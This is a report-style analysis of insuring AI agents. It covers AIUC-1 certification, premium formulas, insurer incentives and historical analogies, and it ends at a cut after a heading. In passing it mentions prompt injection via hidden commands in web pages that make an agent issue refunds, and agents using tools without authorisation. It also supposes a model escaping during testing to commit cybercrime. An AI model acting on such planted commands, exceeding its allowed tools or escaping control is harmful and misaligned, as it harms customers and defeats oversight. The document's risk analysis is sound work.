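Trout and colleagues propose that insurers get data directly from cloud companies and model providers. The data could include which model the vendor uses, whether it has turned off the provider's content filters, which tools the agent calls, and whether people are really approving its riskier actions. An insurer could then see if a customer-service agent had started giving financial advice. They mostly propose these partnerships for a later stage of the market, and for now they recommend frequent audits and repeated tests.

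This kind of monitoring can easily miss false answers. An agent that invents a refund rule doesn't crash or trigger an alarm, and its activity records look normal. To catch the error, someone has to compare a sample of the agent's answers with the fare rules. The airline can do this itself, and it will usually notice a problem sooner than an insurer would.

After a claim, an investigator can reconstruct what the agent read, what it answered and which tools it used. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompt on the underlying model without the vendor's additions, which helps show whether the model or the vendor's software caused the error. The investigator should also ask whether managers ignored warnings from earlier tests.

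This depends on logs that the vendor must have kept before anything went wrong. Some evidence may be beyond the vendor's control, such as a web page that contained a hidden command and has since changed. Claims data may also take a year or more to influence new policies, and lawyers may suppress the findings, as they have after some cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured report before they settle a major claim, and the airline could ask in its contract for a copy of that report.

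### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 combines many of these tools in one standard for AI agents. AIUC introduced it in 2025 and sells insurance linked to it. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls across six areas in the January 2026 version. The middle column below follows the auditor Schellman's summary, which the Cloud Security Alliance published. The last column applies each area to the airline.

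| Area | What the standard covers | A failure it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Data policies, access controls, safeguards against leaks | The agent shows a passenger someone else's booking |
| Security | Attack tests, access controls, monitoring | A hidden command makes the agent send a refund |
| Safety | Outside tests, monitoring, human review of flagged outputs | The agent gives dangerous advice to a distressed passenger |
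| Reliability | Tests for false answers and unauthorised tool use | The agent invents a refund rule |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes, failure plans, checks on suppliers | Nobody knows who may switch the agent off |
| Society | Guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse | Someone uses the agent to write malware |

Aguardic, which sells compliance software, counts seven requirements for data and privacy, nine for security and 12 for safety. Some of the security requirements are optional, so two certified vendors may have different protections.

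The requirements on false answers are most relevant to the airline. According to Trout and colleagues, control D001 calls for filters that check whether the source material supports an answer, and for citations that users can see. The vendor must also pass an outside evaluation. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups, reports that control D002 requires independent testing for false answers at least every three months. By comparison, ISO 42001, the best-known international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations.

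Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) describes a library of more than 5,000 attack scenarios, along with attacks by human testers. Many of the scenarios are variations on the same attack, so the total overstates how varied the tests are. The airline should ask how many of them involve refunds, bookings or fare rules. A certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor has to pass further technical tests each quarter to keep it.

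Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, found no published procedure for handling a vendor that fails a quarterly test. The airline therefore can't tell from the public rules whether a failing vendor would lose its certificate immediately, get time to fix the problem, or keep it until the next audit. The airline should ask the vendor to report any failed test within a few days.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that the requirements for such agents cover protecting secrets such as passwords, writing secure code, and securing MCP, a common way to connect an agent to other software. These address real dangers, because a coding agent can write a flaw into a program or copy a password into a public file. Gustafsson (2026), in *Lovable is now the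 first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, put the total at 51 requirements in July.

Frequent revision helps the AIUC-1 standard keep up with new attacks, but two certificates may reflect different requirements as a result. A buyer should ask which version the vendor passed.

### The application, the model and catastrophic misuse

AIUC-1 tests the vendor's application. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* describes it as a certification for "a specific AI system or product". Trout and colleagues note that AIUC-1 has no controls for upstream cloud or model providers.

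The tests still exercise the model, because the agent needs it to answer. If the model tends to invent refund rules, the testers may notice, and the vendor can add a filter or restrict the agent's topics. But the certificate doesn't show how the frontier developer trained the model, how well it protects the model from theft, or how the model would behave in another product. Accountability covers checks on suppliers, which gives the vendor a reason to question the developer but doesn't require the developer to answer.

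The requirements on catastrophic misuse are short. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls* describes two controls, F001 on AI-enabled cyberattacks and F002 on catastrophic misuse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the vendor must implement or document guardrails against both. The security expert Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy requirements in this area and in parts of the safety area.

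A vendor could presumably meet F002 by describing the guardrails that the frontier developer built into the model. That would be reasonable for an airline chatbot, whose vendor has no expertise in biological weapons. But it makes an AIUC-1 certificate very weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because the standard doesn't examine the frontier developers, who could do the most to reduce that risk.

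### One company as author, tester and seller

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also runs the technical tests, while Schellman, the first accredited auditor, collects other evidence and writes reports. AIUC is independent of the vendors it tests but has a financial interest in the results, because a certified vendor can become an insurance customer.

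Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also points out that the vendor chooses its auditor, so an auditor known for being strict may lose business. The vendor also decides which agent to certify, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent". It could submit a version that only answers questions and sell the airline one that issues refunds.

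AIUC's founders reply that they have a financial stake in getting it right, because they lose money when a certified agent causes claims. On The Cognitive Revolution, Dattani adds that insurers don't want rules that are too lax, because they pay for failures, or too onerous, because then nobody would buy the insurance.

How good this reply is depends on how much AIUC would lose. According to Mindgard, AIUC earns commission on the policies it sells for an insurer, possibly with extra commission when claims are low. Suppose it earned 15% of a $300,000 premium, plus a bonus of $30,000 in a good year. If the agent then caused a $5 million claim, AIUC would lose the bonus and perhaps its relationship with the insurer, but it would keep the $45,000. The insurer would pay nearly all of the $5 million. (These figures are invented, because AIUC's real terms aren't public.)

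This gives AIUC a better incentive than the rating agencies had, but a weaker one than the insurer has. The insurer, reportedly Beazley, has the most to lose from a lenient test. The airline should ask whether the insurer's underwriters review the test results themselves or just accept the certificate.

AIUC isn't the only company to combine these roles. *From Audit to Insurance* (Dawson, 2026) describes how Armilla also began by evaluating AI systems before it moved towards insurance. Combining the roles makes sense because the people who test agents know the most about how those agents fail. AIUC's investors create another possible conflict of interest. According to Fortune, they include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, whose investment would matter more if AIUC began to rate frontier models.

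Separating the roles doesn't solve the problem if the vendor still pays the tester. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals to let AI developers choose and pay their own certifiers. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that the company judging the risk has its own capital at stake. A buyer can apply the same principle on a small scale by preferring a policy whose insurer chooses the tester and receives the full report.

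### Test scores in place of past claims

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, which are scarce for AI and quickly go out of date. In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues propose using test scores instead. Dattani makes the same argument in The Cognitive Revolution, calling red-team results a "massive pool of synthetic data" for insurers.

The report gives a simple formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

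Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next two factors adjust for the agent's design and the industry it works in. The accumulation factor accounts for the chance that many policyholders have losses at once. Red teaming helps estimate the worst likely incident, performance evaluations help estimate the probability, and usage records supply the exposure.

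Suppose the airline's agent has 7.3 million conversations a year, one in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $2,000. Expected claims are then $146,000. With a system factor of 0.9, a sector factor of 1.1, an accumulation factor of 1.3 and a profit margin of 10%, the premium comes to about $209,000.

The method improves on relying on past claims because it measures the agent the vendor is selling now and can distinguish between two vendors' agents that use the same model but have different safeguards. Premiums based on an industry average would be the same for both vendors.

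The probability of a claim is the least reliable input to the premium. If one conversation in 10,000 leads to a claim, rather than one in 100,000, the right premium is about $2.1 million. A test of a few thousand conversations can't reliably tell these rates apart. It also counts wrong answers, not claims, so Insurance Thought Leadership's objection to Armilla applies here too.

Underwriters also lack independent evaluations, since many scores come from the company that built the system or from a firm that hopes to sell that company something. Gallagher Re's warning about unreliable evaluations applies here. Even Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks more useful for spotting trends than for pricing a particular agent.

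The report's authors have an interest in the answer. Four of the 37 work at AIUC, including two of its founders, and five work at the insurers QBE and Generali. Others come from brokers, universities, research groups, Anthropic and OpenAI, and only Trout takes responsibility for everything the report says. The mix of expertise makes the report more useful as a plan for the industry, but evidence that test scores predict insurance claims is still missing. Insurers could produce it by publishing scores alongside later claims.

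Until they do, a buyer can reasonably trust a good test to show which of two agents is safer, but shouldn't assume the premium accurately reflects the difference.

### When safety work pays for the vendor

Suppose a vendor pays an annual premium of $300,000, and its insurer offers a 20% discount for passing an audit that would require $400,000 of safety work. The discount would save $60,000 a year, so the vendor would need almost seven years to recover its costs, even if the work needed no upkeep. With a 40% discount, it would still need more than three years.

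The insurer can't afford a discount larger than the amount the safety work saves it in claims. If it expects to pay $180,000 a year in claims and the work would halve that, any discount above $90,000 would lose it money. The discount also leaves out the value of preventing harm that the insurer would never pay for, such as losses above the policy limit or mistakes that nobody sues over.

A contract that requires the insurance can change the vendor's decision. Suppose the airline offers a $5 million contract that would earn the vendor $1 million in profit before the cost of the safety work. If the vendor must pass the audit to get the contract, spending $400,000 on the work brings it $1 million in profit and $60,000 in premium savings, a net gain of $660,000.

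Let P be the premium, d the discount as a fraction of the premium, C the cost of the safety work, V the profit from the contract, and q the increase in the vendor's chance of winning the contract if it passes the audit. The vendor gains from doing the work if dP + qV is greater than C. In this example, q has to be more than 34 percentage points.

The wording of the clause largely determines q. If the airline accepts any AI policy with a high enough limit, the vendor can buy from an insurer that doesn't require an audit. Then q is close to zero, and the safety work would cost the vendor $340,000 more than it saves. The airline would receive a similar certificate with or without the audit, so to get the safety benefit, it has to require an audit as well as insurance.

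A single small contract can't cover the cost of this much work. A $100,000 contract with a 20% profit margin earns the vendor $20,000. Twenty such contracts would earn it $400,000, and the work would pay for itself only if passing the audit raised the vendor's chance of winning each one by more than 85 percentage points. This is the best argument for a shared standard like AIUC-1, since one audit can satisfy many buyers. But the vendor will look for the cheapest way to pass, and if $20,000 of paperwork is enough, it has no reason to spend $400,000 on the agent.

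### Telling a demanding condition from a paper exercise

Strict conditions can also leave the buyer without an insurance payout. Trout and colleagues want standards to give insurers grounds to refuse claims when a policyholder falls out of compliance, but a vendor could miss a quarterly test without the airline knowing. The airline should ask for a condition that gives the vendor a deadline to fix the problem and restricts the agent in the meantime. The insurer should be able to refuse claims only for deliberate breaches or false statements.

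The vendor's broker should be able to answer the questions below. Several build on Zeltser's advice to buyers. If the airline has time for only one, it should ask what the vendor had to change to get the insurance.

| Question | Sign of a demanding condition | Sign of a paper exercise |
|---|---|---|
| What did the vendor change to get cover? | It fixed named faults and passed a retest | It wrote new policies |
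| What did the tester examine? | The live agent, with its tools, data and model version listed | "The agent", or only the vendor's documents |
| Who chose the tester? | The insurer that pays the claims | The vendor, and the insurer saw only the certificate |
| What counted as a pass? | A stated score on realistic tasks and long attacks | Proof that a safeguard exists |
| How recent are the results? | The latest quarter, with failures included | The last annual certificate |
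| What triggers a new test? | A new model, tool or power, such as issuing refunds | Nothing until renewal |
| What happens after a failed test? | A repair deadline, limits on the agent and notice to the buyer | No written procedure |
| Do results affect the terms? | The insurer has refused vendors and charges weak ones more | Nearly everyone gets cover at a similar price |
| What happens after an incident? | The vendor keeps full logs and the buyer sees the findings | The findings stay with the lawyers |

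## What other industries show about insurers and safety

AI insurance is too new for anyone to know whether its conditions reduce harm. Insurers have covered fires, surgery and computer break-ins for much longer, but scholars still disagree about how much insurers have improved safety in those areas.

### The dispute over insurers as regulators

*Outsourcing Regulation*, by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), argues that insurers can regulate safety better than governments in some areas. Insurers gather data from many policyholders and claims, while a government inspector sees only a small sample of what an industry does. Insurers also lose money when they misjudge a risk, and inspectors don't. Safer customers file fewer claims, which lets an insurer charge less than its competitors.

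Their article gives the example of LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. In the condensed version from the Cato Institute, they explain that LoJack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. A car owner has no reason to pay for that wider benefit, but an insurer that covers many cars gains from it, and insurers often gave 20% discounts for LoJack. An insurer that covers many AI agents could gain similarly if one vendor's fix prevented claims against other vendors.

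Ben-Shahar and Logue also point to workers' compensation, which pays injured workers regardless of fault and which US employers must insure. Insurers adjust each employer's premium to its injury record, and there is some direct evidence that this made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. But Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's.

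Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers rarely make an activity safer than it would be without insurance. In their view, most of what looks like regulation by insurers only offsets the carelessness that insurance causes.

Suppose a vendor's agent would cause $500,000 of harm a year if the vendor had no insurance. Once insured, the vendor checks the agent less often and the harm rises to $600,000. The insurer then requires tests that cut it to $520,000. The insurer can truthfully claim that its tests prevent $80,000 of harm a year, but the public is still $20,000 worse off than it would be without the insurance.

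Competition can also discourage insurers from paying for prevention, as Trout explains in summarising Abraham and Schwarcz. If an insurer spends $50,000 on improving a vendor's AI agent and this saves $30,000 a year in claims, it must keep the vendor as a customer for 20 months to recover the cost. After the first year, a rival that spent nothing can offer the safer vendor a lower premium. The vendor might also decide it no longer needs insurance, although a buyer's insurance requirement would prevent it from dropping its cover.

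Sceptics have good examples too. Trout cites research finding that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent corporate misconduct, and that employment insurers mostly coach employers on avoiding lawsuits. Another study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful.

Nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm overall, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses. The two sides disagree about how often insurance reduces harm, which is hard to settle because careful people may choose different insurance from careless ones. One US study of car insurance separated this selection effect from the effect of monitoring on how people drive. It found that safer drivers were more likely to let insurers monitor them, and that they became another 30% safer once they did.

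Many of the best-known success stories lack that kind of evidence. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an article by authors from AIUC, describes how a fire insurer founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment. Trout notes that US workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers responsible for injuries and insurers sent in safety engineers. Machinery and working practices also improved over those years, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed to the fall.

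### Underwriters Laboratories and electrical fires

Electric lighting brought a new fire risk to buildings in the late 19th century, and property insurers had to pay for the damage. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to deal with these hazards. A single insurer would have struggled to test every lamp, switch and cable in the buildings it covered, but a shared laboratory could test each design once and give all insurers the result.

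This gave manufacturers a reason to meet UL's standards, since a product that didn't would be harder to sell to anyone who needed fire insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that builders, firefighters, courts and lawmakers also came to accept many of the fire-safety standards the insurance industry had developed.

Insurers clearly deserve credit for creating UL, but it is much harder to say how many fires it prevented. Electricity use grew enormously, so the number of electrical fires could have risen even as each building became safer. Cities also introduced wiring rules and inspections, and manufacturers had their own reasons to improve their products. A good estimate would compare similar towns where insurers began requiring tested equipment at different times. Without such a comparison, UL is strong evidence that insurers can create a lasting safety standard, but weaker evidence that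 the standard caused a particular fall in fires.

Trout and colleagues want similar standards for AI agents, but the cases differ in important ways. Fire insurers paid for a burnt building whoever was to blame, so preventing fires was one of the few ways to reduce their claims. A liability insurer can also save money by winning in court. A vendor can change an AI agent the day after it passes a test, whereas a lamp stays much the same. Insurers set up UL together, while AIUC-1 belongs to a single company that sells insurance.

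### Anaesthesia and the Closed Claims Project

The Closed Claims Project began in 1985, when American anaesthetists were facing high malpractice insurance premiums. The American Society of Anesthesiologists arranged for doctors to study insurers' files on claims that had ended. A hospital might see a particular kind of fatal mistake only once in many years, but the pooled files let reviewers find the same mistake in many hospitals.

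In many cases, a patient wasn't getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time. Two devices could give an earlier warning: a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. Both became routine in operating theatres. Trout and colleagues credit the project with best practices that helped sharply reduce deaths and made insurance easier to get.

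The insurers mainly contributed their records, while doctors did the analysis and changed how they worked. The society adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, a year after the project began, so the project can't have been the only cause of them. Drugs, training and equipment were also improving. Claim files also leave out patients who came to no harm, so they can show what went wrong but not how often. A fall in claims could mean fewer injuries or just fewer lawsuits. The project probably helped save lives, but it is hard to say how many.

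AI vendors could benefit from the same kind of pooling. If one airline's AI agent invents a refund rule, the vendor may treat the error as a one-off. An insurer with claims from 40 vendors might notice that the same design mistake had caused several of the claims. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of AI incidents for insurers. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on NASA's reporting system for aviation.

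Many contracts require the vendor to keep everything about the customer's business confidential, which could stop it from sharing what it learned from a failure. The airline could instead let the vendor share incident reports with its insurer and a common database after removing passengers' details and the airline's name.

### Why cyber insurance disappointed its supporters

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to AI insurance, and its record is much less encouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, trace its growth to a 2002 California law that made companies report thefts of personal data. People who learned that their data had been stolen sued, and companies bought insurance against the cost. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, more than the cost of investigating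 it. (Schwarcz is the co-author of the 2022 critique, and Wolff studies cybersecurity policy.)

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government hoped that insurers would use their claims data to find out which protections worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, much faster than Congress could pass a law. The market did grow, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve security.

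Part of the problem was that insurers lacked good data. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but could hide most other attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, surprised insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff report in a companion piece, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), that insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

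Insurers learned less than they could have from the claims they received, partly because their own lawyers sometimes kept findings out of the record. This left insurers with poor evidence about which protections to require.

They also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes while some of its older accounts still needed only a password. An engineer inspecting the systems might have found those accounts, but brokers and customers wanted quick, light checks, and an insurer that insisted on more could lose business to a competitor.

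Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent $1 million on better security could pay the same premium as a careless competitor.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be at least as bad for AI. Companies can hide most AI failures, and sometimes the victim won't know that AI was involved. Experts agree less about how to make AI safe than about how to secure a computer network, and few insurers employ people who could examine an AI system. AI losses also fall under several types of insurance, which may keep any one group of underwriters from building up much expertise.

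Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many AI failures are accidents, which should in principle be easier to predict than the deliberate attacks behind nearly all cyber incidents. They think insurers could build reliable models of self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and may become frequent enough to study. They also accept that performance insurance has worked for some narrow uses of AI. For most other systems, they expect the technology to change too fast for past losses to be a good guide.

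An airline's AI customer-service agent falls between a self-driving car and a secret cyberattack in how much data insurers can get about its failures. It may make mistakes often enough to measure, and an airline that already checks a sample of its answers could require the vendor to share the results with its insurer. This would solve part of the data problem for that agent, but not for the whole market.

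Trout replies that cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan policyholders' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the necessary data. They have also come to agree on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly credits insurers' nervousness about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication common.

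This is good evidence that insurers can spread a precaution once they agree on it. It is less clear how many attacks insurers prevented this way, since companies also had other reasons to adopt multi-factor authentication, including the attacks themselves. Insurers also still find it hard to check whether customers have set it up properly, according to Schwarcz and Wolff.

Trout also argues that insurers have priced cyber risk well overall. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, US cyber insurers' loss ratio was only 32.4%, so they paid out about a third of their premiums in claims. But a low loss ratio doesn't show that customers are safer. If an insurer collects $300,000 in premiums and pays $150,000 in claims, its loss ratio is 50%. If attacks double its claims and it doubles its premiums, the ratio is still 50%, although there is twice as much harm. Trout notes that exclusions and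 low limits helped to keep cyber insurance profitable, and that accurate pricing overall is little evidence that each customer pays the right price.

Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes the rise mainly to the pandemic, because the sudden move to remote work made companies easier to attack. The pandemic probably explains part of the rise, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims from 2019, before the pandemic began.

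Cyber insurers failed to reward good security in general, as the sceptics say. They did eventually agree on a few specific protections, as Trout says, but only after about 20 years and some heavy losses. This gives AI buyers a reason to ask for a few precautions that someone can check. A requirement that a person approve every refund above $200, which the airline's own engineers can test, is much easier to verify than a requirement for "responsible AI governance".

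Both sides also want companies to disclose more. Trout thinks laws that forced companies to report breaches pushed insurers back towards preventing harm, because there was less to gain from hiding breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff go further and argue that governments should require AI companies to report harms and carry out audits and tests, instead of waiting for insurers to do it. The airline doesn't have to wait for governments or insurers, because its contract can require the vendor to report serious failures to it and the insurer.

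### Trout's framework

In his December 2025 paper, Trout tries to explain why insurance reduces harm in some industries and not in others. His framework first identifies why a firm takes too little care, then considers whether insurers can correct it. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurance company, but says it didn't fund the research.

The reason for starting with the firm is that insurance can't improve on a firm that already takes every worthwhile precaution. It can only make that firm more careless. Trout describes several distortions that insurance might correct:

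- The firm couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause.
- Safety research is expensive, and competitors can copy the results.
- Customers can't tell how safe the product is.
- One firm's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, but each firm leaves the work of preventing it to the others.
- The firm is so close to failing for lack of profit that it worries less about future lawsuits.
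- Managers expect the government to help after a disaster.
- People overlook rare disasters, especially overconfident founders and managers who expect to leave before one happens.

The net regulatory effect is r − m, where r is the harm that the insurer's efforts prevent and m is the extra harm that moral hazard causes. In the earlier example, r was $80,000 and m was $100,000, so the effect was −$20,000. The distortions determine how large a reduction in harm is worthwhile. If the uninsured vendor causes $500,000 of harm, and would cause $490,000 if it took every precaution worth its cost, even a perfect insurer could achieve a worthwhile reduction of only $10,000. If the vendor would cause $200,000 with those precautions, the worthwhile reduction could be as much as $300,000.

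Whether insurers achieve any of this depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market. Insurers put more effort into large business customers, because one inspection can prevent a bigger loss. They do better with risks that change slowly and harms that lead to prompt claims. With asbestos, for example, the largest claims came decades after workers had breathed it in, too late for a higher premium to change how the employer behaved.

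Trout finds that the best results usually come from mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, and from insurers that specialise in one industry. Members of a mutual benefit directly when losses fall, and they can put pressure on each other. Having few competing insurers also helps, since each keeps more of the benefit of its safety work. Studies have found that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

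A monopoly insurer has a drawback if victims must prove negligence. Courts often judge a firm by comparing it with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry would want every firm to meet that standard, but might not want to raise it, because customers that fell short of the new standard could then look negligent. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

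The framework is more useful than a list of successes and failures, but Trout doesn't say how much weight each of its many factors should carry, so one could use it to explain almost any result after the fact. He acknowledges that the framework needs more testing against evidence. For now, it is better suited to deciding where to look for a safety benefit than to estimating the benefit's size.

### An ordinary AI vendor

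The airline's vendor has $2 million in assets, a $5 million policy and business customers who can leave if the agent works badly. The table applies Trout's framework to this vendor.

| Feature of the case | What it means for safety |
|---|---|
| The vendor could pay only part of a large claim | More to gain from insurance |
| Customers can't easily measure how often the agent is wrong | More to gain |
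| The vendor is young and may be short of cash | More to gain |
| Customers can switch to a competitor after a bad failure | Less to gain |
| The policy is small | The insurer has little reason to inspect closely |
| The technology changes quickly | Past claims are a poor guide to which precautions work |
| The insurer may specialise in AI but isn't a mutual | Better than a general insurer, but without a mutual's advantages |
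| Several new insurers are competing for customers | Pressure to keep checks light |

The potential gain is large, but the insurer isn't well placed to achieve it. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. The airline's vendor pays a $60,000 premium. If its insurer spent a tenth of that on inspection, the $6,000 might pay for a few days of an engineer's time each year. The insurer can do more if many vendors share the cost of developing a test.

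The insurer can probably help most by giving customers a judgement they can trust. Trout lists this among the few things insurers can clearly do to make products safer, along with funding safety research that competitors would otherwise copy and protecting an industry's shared reputation. The last two need cooperation well beyond one contract.

The airline can improve the conditions somewhat by preferring a specialist insurer, or by accepting a policy that runs for two or three years so that the insurer has time to benefit from its safety work. It could also make the vendor liable for false answers even when the vendor wasn't negligent, which would leave the insurer less to gain from arguing about fault. That change works only if the policy covers liability that the vendor takes on by contract, which many policies exclude.

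### Routine failures and harm to outsiders

Trout divides accidents by who suffers the harm and by how large and frequent they are. He defines a catastrophe as a rare accident that causes more than $100 million of harm. The examples below are based on his, except for the refund rule.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | An agent invents refund rules | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted text |
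| Rare and catastrophic | A coding agent's mistake shuts down a customer's main technology platform | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

Trout expects insurance to improve safety least for small product failures and most for catastrophes that harm outsiders. A vendor whose agent keeps inventing refund rules will hear about it from the airline, and may lose the contract if it doesn't fix the problem. The airline can test other agents, ask for a discount or add a guarantee. Insurance has less to add when customers already put this much pressure on the vendor. (The airline's passengers didn't choose the vendor, but the airline has to answer their complaints, so most of the pressure still gets through.)

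A hospital attacked by an escaped model has no such power over the model's developer, because it never bought the product and so can't cancel a contract or negotiate a lower price. The developer may never have had an accident like this, which makes the danger easy to ignore, and the damage could exceed everything it owns. Insurance could improve safety far more here because little else pushes the developer to be careful.

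Insurers also behave differently when a single claim could ruin them. When losses are small, an insurer entering a new market can sell low limits, wait for claims and adjust its prices. An insurer covering catastrophes can't wait for a claim, so it has to study the risk and inspect the policyholder in advance, as nuclear insurers do. Insuring catastrophes may also create less moral hazard. In one experiment, insurance had less effect on how careful people were when the risk was very unlikely, perhaps because they were hardly thinking about it anyway.

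Studies of pollution insurance fit Trout's prediction. For frequent, minor pollution, insurance sometimes seems to have made firms more careless, and at best it made them slightly more careful. For serious accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, it seems to have reduced harm. This is some of the best evidence for the framework, but the studies don't isolate the effect of accident size. For example, at least one study of routine pollution looked at firms in China, where the law and the insurance market differ from those in the United States.

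The prediction isn't convenient for Trout's employer, AIUC, because its main customers are companies whose AI agents mostly cause routine failures. But his proposed solution is to require frontier developers to buy far more insurance, which could be good for the whole AI insurance industry.

It also holds only if the insurer would have to pay for most of the catastrophe. An insurer with a $5 million limit pays the same amount whether an accident causes $5 million of harm or $5 billion. It has a financial reason to make such accidents less likely, but not to make the worst ones smaller. The airline's insurance requirement therefore mainly affects the kind of failure where Trout expects insurers to add the least.

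## Whether the pressure reaches frontier developers

An insurer can require a vendor to add a filter or to stop its agent from issuing refunds, but only the frontier developer decides how to train the model, how to guard it from theft and when to withhold it from release. The airline's insurance requirement can influence those decisions only if some of the cost of a model failure passes from the airline, through the vendor and its insurer, to the developer.

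### Following a claim upstream

In the first section, the vendor's insurer paid $1.4 million of the airline's $1.5 million claim. In a variation on that case, the fault begins in the model, because the developer released an update that made it more likely to ignore the fare rules the vendor had given it.

An insurer that pays a vendor's claim usually takes over the vendor's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. This is called subrogation, and it is the most direct way for an insurer to make a developer pay. But the insurer gets only the rights the vendor had. Model providers' terms often disclaim liability for false outputs, so there may be no claim to take over, and if there is one, a liability cap can reduce it. If a vendor spends $150,000 a year on the model, under terms that cap the developer's liability at a year's fees, the insurer could recover at most a tenth of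 a $1.5 million loss.

Developers do promise to bear some losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed indemnities with no upper limit on what it could owe. But an indemnity covers only the losses it names. Developers most often offer one for copyright claims over a model's output, which would not cover an airline's losses if its AI agent invented a refund rule.

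People outside these contracts can also try suing the developer directly. The pharmacy customer who ended up in hospital can try this because, unlike the vendor, she never agreed to the developer's terms. The airline's passengers would find it harder, because courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that caused only financial loss. The developer is therefore least likely to pay for the everyday failures that an airline's insurance clause deals with best.

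Injury claims are more likely to reach a frontier developer. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of a teenager who died by suicide after allegedly using ChatGPT. OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to the public, so that claim doesn't depend on any vendor's insurance.

### Why the upstream exclusion matters

Trout and colleagues recommend excluding upstream model failures from coverage, which protects the insurer but also removes most of its interest in how safe the model is.

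Suppose the insurer expects the vendor to claim $25,000 a year for faults in its own software and $15,000 for faults in the model. Switching to a safer model would cut the claims for model faults by $10,000. If the policy covers both kinds of fault, the insurer could take up to $10,000 off the premium of a vendor that switched, but if it excludes model faults, the insurer has no reason to offer a discount because the switch would save it nothing.

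Let M be the expected yearly loss from model faults, r the fraction of that loss a safer model would prevent, and k the fraction of such losses the policy covers. If the vendor switches to the safer model, the insurer saves an expected krM a year, so it can't afford a larger discount than that. If the policy excludes these losses entirely, k is zero and the insurer can't afford any discount for switching.

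The vendor then bears the $15,000, so it has its own reason to prefer a safer model. But with $2 million in assets, it would go bankrupt before paying for the worst failures. It also sees only its own incidents, while an insurer sees those of many customers.

"Failure of a model provider" could mean an outage or a botched update that affects every customer at once, or it could mean any mistake that starts in the model, including a large share of false answers. Under the broader reading, an investigator who reruns a passenger's question on the bare model and gets the same invented rule would give the insurer a reason not to pay.

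The airline should ask for the narrow version. A sub-limit for model failures would also help, since it keeps k above zero. Another option is an exclusion that applies only when one fault affects more than, say, 100 of the insurer's policyholders. This protects the insurer from many claims at once but still makes it pay for isolated errors.

Some insurers already take the model into account. Testudo's price, for example, depends partly on which company supplies it. But the sums are tiny for the developer. If higher premiums led 500 vendors, each spending $150,000 a year, to leave a developer, it would lose $75 million a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, $75 million is about 0.1% of a year's revenue. Insurers would probably have more influence if they published their ratings of each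 model, because large customers could use them whether or not they needed insurance.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

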